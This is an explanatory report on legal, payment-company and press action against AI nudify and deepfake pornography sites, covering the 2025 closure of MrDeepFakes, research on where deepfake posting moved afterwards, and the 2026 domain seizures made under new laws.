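"No longer accessible in California" is a weaker result than closure, because a site that blocks Californians can still sell images to customers elsewhere, including images of women who live in California. In February 2026, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that 11 sites had been shut down, at least in California, only one more than eight months earlier.

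A second defendant had settled by then, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three others, including Itai Tech. A court can issue one when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Collecting a penalty from an absent foreign company may be difficult, but a judgment could give registrars and payment companies a clearer reason to stop serving it. Chiu told Mantzarlis that technology companies "adjacent to and facilitating this trade" needed to do more.

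In July 2026 Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 apps that can create non-consensual nude images. TechSpot reported that he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales by hosting the apps, processing their payments and taking a share of the proceeds. He gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026).

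Apple and Google have less excuse than a card network for not knowing what they help sell, because their stores list the apps and their own payment systems collect the money. ISD found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026 but none when it repeated the searches in June, so the companies had apparently already acted against the most obvious nudify apps. The apps in Chiu's letters mostly advertised face-swapping, so a search for words such as "nudify" could easily have missed them.

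### The risk to lawful material

Pressure on payment companies can also lead platforms to remove lawful sexual material. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, asked payment companies to stop processing payments for platforms that sold games featuring rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Soon afterwards the game store Steam removed some adult games and banned content that might break its payment companies' rules. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search and browsing during a review, including many that had nothing to do with those subjects. It later made free adult games searchable again.

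Developers whose games disappeared also had trouble knowing whom to blame, because each company involved could attribute the decision to another. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms. Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors and banks had raised concerns and cited Mastercard's rules.

Supporters of #MyImageMyChoice can reply that its petition targets sites dedicated to image abuse. Steam and itch.io sold thousands of unobjectionable products, and losing card payments would have put their whole businesses at risk, so they had a strong reason to remove too much. MrDeepFakes had no comparable catalogue of lawful work to lose, and neither do websites that exist to undress women in photographs.

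This reply is convincing for sites like those, but companies may still remove more than a campaign asks them to. Collective Shout had also objected to particular kinds of game, and itch.io hid far more. The petition refers to more than 9,500 websites but doesn't list them, so a payment company could not use it as a blacklist. General image editors are a harder case, because they may have many lawful users as well as some who undress people in images without consent.

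A wider ban on adult material would not necessarily catch more offenders either. Stripe already had such a ban when it gave an account to the Californian company, which disguised its sales as those of a hiring site. The same ban would have excluded a lawful adult business that described itself honestly. Checking who controls an account and where its customers come from would do more to expose a network like Clothoff's, with less risk to lawful sellers.

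## Why did MrDeepFakes close in 2025, and what followed?

MrDeepFakes went offline at the start of May 2025. Its operators wrote that a company had withdrawn an essential service and that the site had lost data. They did not name the company, and nobody has independently confirmed their account. Reporters had recently confronted the man they believed was running the site, which probably helps explain why it never came back. No evidence connects the closure with #MyImageMyChoice. In the following months, activity grew in the deepfake and AI-made pornography sections of three other websites.

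### The first week of May

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent. The Senate had already passed it and President Trump had indicated that he would sign it, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat 28 April as the day the law became effectively imminent.

On Sunday 4 May, the MrDeepFakes landing page showed a "Shutdown Notice", CBS News reported. The operators wrote that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. They said they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be a relaunch was fake. They expected the domain to expire eventually and said the notice would disappear after about a week.

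At least seven outlets covered the closure on Monday 5 May, according to the list in the OECD's *Notorious AI-Powered Deepfake Porn Site Shuts Down* (2025). By then the site's videos and forums were gone. 404 Media said in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* that it did not know which service had cut the site off, or why.

On 7 May, Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Danish outlets Politiken and Tjekdet published a joint investigation that identified David Do, a hospital pharmacist in Ontario, as a key figure behind the site. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May, fifteen days after the notice appeared.

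### What could have caused the closure

The operators' explanation fits the dates, but their notice is the only evidence for it. An operator who wanted to quit because reporters had found him could have written the same notice. Even if a provider did withdraw, its reason might have been an unpaid bill, a complaint, the new law or a journalist's question.

The House vote came only six days before the notice. Civitai, a platform for sharing AI image models, had already changed its content policies in April because it expected closer scrutiny, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. A cautious hosting company might have dropped MrDeepFakes for the same reason.

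But the Act was not yet in force, and the three other websites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied were still active at the end of September. Even if the vote worried MrDeepFakes' provider, the companies serving those sites were evidently not worried enough to drop them. CBS News said it was unclear whether the vote and the closure were connected. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite an NPR report as suggesting a connection, but the version New Hampshire Public Radio carried only mentions the vote alongside the closure.

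Timing is also part of the case that the reporters influenced the closure. In a thread that its founder posted on 7 May, Bellingcat (2025) noted that the site had announced its closure soon after reporters approached Do for comment, and concluded that the closure "seems related to our investigation". The reporters had traced Do through cryptocurrency payments, usernames on several forums and internet address data, then confronted him at work and in his car, according to 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*.

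Bellingcat's founder had an interest in crediting his own organisation, and he didn't say when the operator was first approached. Still, the approach would explain the promise never to relaunch, because a man whom several news organisations are about to name has a strong reason to stop. The loss of a provider doesn't explain it, since an operator who has lost only a host can look for another.

In January 2025, according to 404 Media, Der Spiegel said it had identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto, but the site stayed up for another four months. The prospect of having his full name published may have prompted the closure in May.

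The MrDeepFakes closure notice appeared three days before CBC and Bellingcat published their investigation with Der Spiegel, so if the investigation contributed to the closure, it was through the reporters' questions. Some later accounts blur this order, including Cole (2026), who wrote in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the site closed "following" the investigation.

The explanations are compatible. Payment companies had closed accounts linked to the nudify tool Clothoff after Bellingcat contacted them. Reporters could have contacted MrDeepFakes' provider in the same way, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Most plausibly, the provider's withdrawal, if it happened, took the site down, and the reporters' approach helped keep it down.

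### Was #MyImageMyChoice involved?

Neither the operators' notice nor the main news reports about the closure mentioned #MyImageMyChoice. The companies named in the campaign's petition are also unlikely to be the provider the site lost. Google's down-ranking had probably reduced the site's traffic a year earlier, but neither that nor a block by Verizon or Visa would have destroyed its data.

The campaign may have helped indirectly by making the site better known to reporters and politicians, but nobody has documented this. The same could be true of any group that had publicly criticised MrDeepFakes.

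#MyImageMyChoice does not seem to have published a reaction of its own. Other opponents of the site were pleased but cautious. In SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, the organisation that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline called the closure a milestone but only "one small brick removed from a towering wall". Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation at the University of California, Berkeley, described it as an "important victory for victims" that had taken far too long, TechIssuesToday reported.

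### Why one lost service could be enough

A deepfake site can replace most of the services it uses, and can often return within days of losing one. The data loss made this case different, and it suggests what kind of provider was involved. Losing a registrar or a protection service should leave the operator's files intact, but a company that stores the videos or the user database can make them unavailable by closing the account. If the notice was accurate and the two losses were connected, the provider was most likely a hosting or storage company.

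The operators would also have needed to lack a usable backup, which is surprising. The site held about 43,000 videos in late 2023. Assuming 200 megabytes per video, they would take up about 8.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The operators may have been careless or afraid to keep such a collection at home, or they may have had a copy and decided not to use it, but we can't tell which from the notice.

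A new host could not have replaced the community's records either. The forum's database would have held the accounts, the technical guides and the history buyers could use to judge sellers. Without it, sellers would have had to rebuild their reputations, which they could do just as easily on another site. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes communities of deepfake makers as historically highly mobile.

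Individual videos will have survived, because uploaders could keep their originals and users had been able to pay for downloads. But the research on where deepfake activity went after May 2025 does not identify a copy of the whole library.

### Where the activity went

Henry Ajder told CBS News that the closure would scatter users, probably towards less mainstream platforms such as Telegram. He expected them to find another home but doubted that it would be "as big and as prominent".

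Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured part of what followed, using posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the House vote and the closure. For each section likely to contain deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site in the proportions that best matched the section's activity before 28 April. They then compared the section's later activity with the combination's.

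They also repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if the events had affected those instead. If a deepfake section differs more from its estimate than any other section does, the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

| Section | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
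| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

The increase on Website A equaled about half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole period, and the increase on 4chan equaled about a third. Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. On Website B, only the AI-generated section clearly grew, and some of its images may not depict real people. Users there choose their own tags, so some may have stopped using "celebrities".

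These results are good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse, but weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes' users moved to these sites, because the researchers counted posts and did not follow individuals. On Website A, activity began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, seven weeks before the closure, so the closure can't have started the rise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to a British Online Safety Act deadline on 16 March.

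The 4chan result has different problems. The whole site was down from 14 to 25 April after an incident, so its users were returning just as the House voted. The 4chan section also ranked first out of ten, which is the best result the test could produce, but a section picked at random would rank first one time in ten.

The growth was still large compared with MrDeepFakes's output. That site had accumulated 43,000 videos over almost six years, or roughly 140 a week. Website A's weekly posts alone rose by more than five times that number. The comparison is rough, since a post may contain a single picture and MrDeepFakes was probably receiving videos faster by 2025, but it makes an overall fall in new material unlikely.

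Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not measure how many people viewed deepfakes, though they argue that rising requests point to growing demand. Website A shows its deepfake section only to registered users, whereas MrDeepFakes showed its library to every visitor. People who used to reach MrDeepFakes through a search engine may not have looked for another site. Ajder could therefore be right that the material became less accessible, even though people were posting more of it.

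The targets on 4chan also differ from those on MrDeepFakes. More than 95 per cent of the people in MrDeepFakes' videos were female celebrities, according to the research that NPR cited. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests board and found that 86.1 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes, and most seemed to concern private individuals. Posters often described the women as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

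Small groups can keep a deepfake board going. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identifies 61 active providers on 4chan who make images, encourage more requests and train newcomers. Some want recognition rather than money, so payment companies have little influence over them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) traces the harm to a network of tools, forums and platforms, of which a site like MrDeepFakes was only one part.

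This outcome has precedents. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. In 2018, two large American sites for sex advertising closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, and within months advertisements had increased on offshore sites, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. The closure of MrDeepFakes also did not affect the tools for making deepfakes. Indicator counted it as progress against the distribution of deepfake nudes but judged that making them was as easy as ever.

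### Action against the alleged administrator

According to Patriquin's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* (2025), Do's employer, Oak Valley Health, opened an internal investigation when the reports appeared. Publishing non-consensual deepfakes was not a crime in Canada at the time, though Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised during the election campaign to make it one. Politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands later called for Do's extradition.

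The official case against David Do is a professional disciplinary proceeding, not a criminal trial. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Hearing 4539 for Do, David* alleges that he "operated and/or posted to" MrDeepFakes between about January 2018 and May 2025, and that this was conduct unbecoming a pharmacist. The wording leaves open whether he ran the site or only contributed to it. The College had not set a hearing date for these allegations when it posted the notice.

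In September 2025 an Australian court imposed a heavier penalty on one of the site's users, ordering him to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women.

### The first seizures under new laws

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave American prosecutors a way to close sites without waiting for a company to act. It covers a sexually explicit fake of an identifiable adult if the person did not consent, the subject is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intended or caused harm. Websites must also remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Independent's *Massive deepfake AI porn site shutting down for good* reported that critics consider the Act too broad and fear that people will use it to censor lawful pornography, LGBTQ+ content and criticism of the government.

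In June 2026 federal authorities used the Act to seize domains for the first time, taking CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of women, including politicians, royalty and journalists, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. Italian police had alerted U.S. authorities, who investigated and shared evidence with France under an international convention on cybercrime. A federal judge found probable cause and issued a warrant for the domains. On 10 June French police arrested a suspect in Nice, and the authorities also seized cryptocurrency.

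The Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced a larger seizure on 14 September 2026. His office took 12 domains under a court order, and Ali (2026) wrote in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* that the office would watch for the same sites under other names. The case began with one survivor's complaint, according to Lane (2026) in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*. Nobody had been charged at the time, and under the state law Bragg relied on, the offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in jail.

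Cole reported that Bragg said his office could act on an image "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan", which would cover most of the public web. A court order can reach a domain through an American registrar or registry even when the operator is abroad, but it is much harder to enforce against a foreign company that ignores it.

When Lane asked about charges, Bragg said he was interested in "the infrastructure of crime" and suggested starting with the people hosting the content, which he called "a very consequential place to be." It isn't clear whether he meant the sites' operators or the companies that rent them servers. If he meant the companies, prosecutors would be turning their attention to the businesses that campaigners have been trying to persuade.

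### How a seizure differs from a provider's withdrawal

A company can withdraw its service within hours without giving a reason. In the case of MrDeepFakes, this left campaigners unable to ask similar companies to follow the example and outsiders unable to check whether the decision was fair. A seizure takes longer because prosecutors need a judge's approval, but it produces a public explanation that the site's owner can contest.

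The two methods also take different things from an operator. MrDeepFakes lost its data but kept its address, which somebody else could register once it expired, along with whatever links and visitors it still attracted. A domain seizure takes the address, but the operator may still have every video and can put them up under a new name. Bradbury (2026) wrote in *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* that the June operation left anonymous hosts, AI models and demand in place. The arrest in Nice is at least as important as the seizure of the two domains, because a suspect in custody can't easily rebuild a site.

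Search engines can also keep traces of a seized site. In July 2026 the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation (ADT) searched 160 domains known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), the think tank found the names of 138 women and nine men, about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

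Only 38 of the politicians had live deepfakes on the sites. The others appeared on "gateway" pages, which gave a politician's name, photographs and personal details beside links to tools for making sexual images of her. Removing finished deepfakes would leave those pages online. Bragg's seizures did affect some of the pages, because eight of the 12 domains he seized were among those ADT had examined. Those eight had exposed 19 of the politicians.

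Google's index still held 47 records from a seized domain. ADT's researchers could not find them with an ordinary search, so someone looking up a politician would probably not have seen them. But the records still linked women's names to the site, and ADT argued that such traces can damage reputations and remind victims of the abuse.

Politicians in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed than those in other countries, which ADT attributed partly to differences in enforcement. A site run from one country can target politicians in all the others, so the finding doesn't show that the laws are useless. An EU ban on AI systems designed to make non-consensual sexual images was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, after ADT finished its search.
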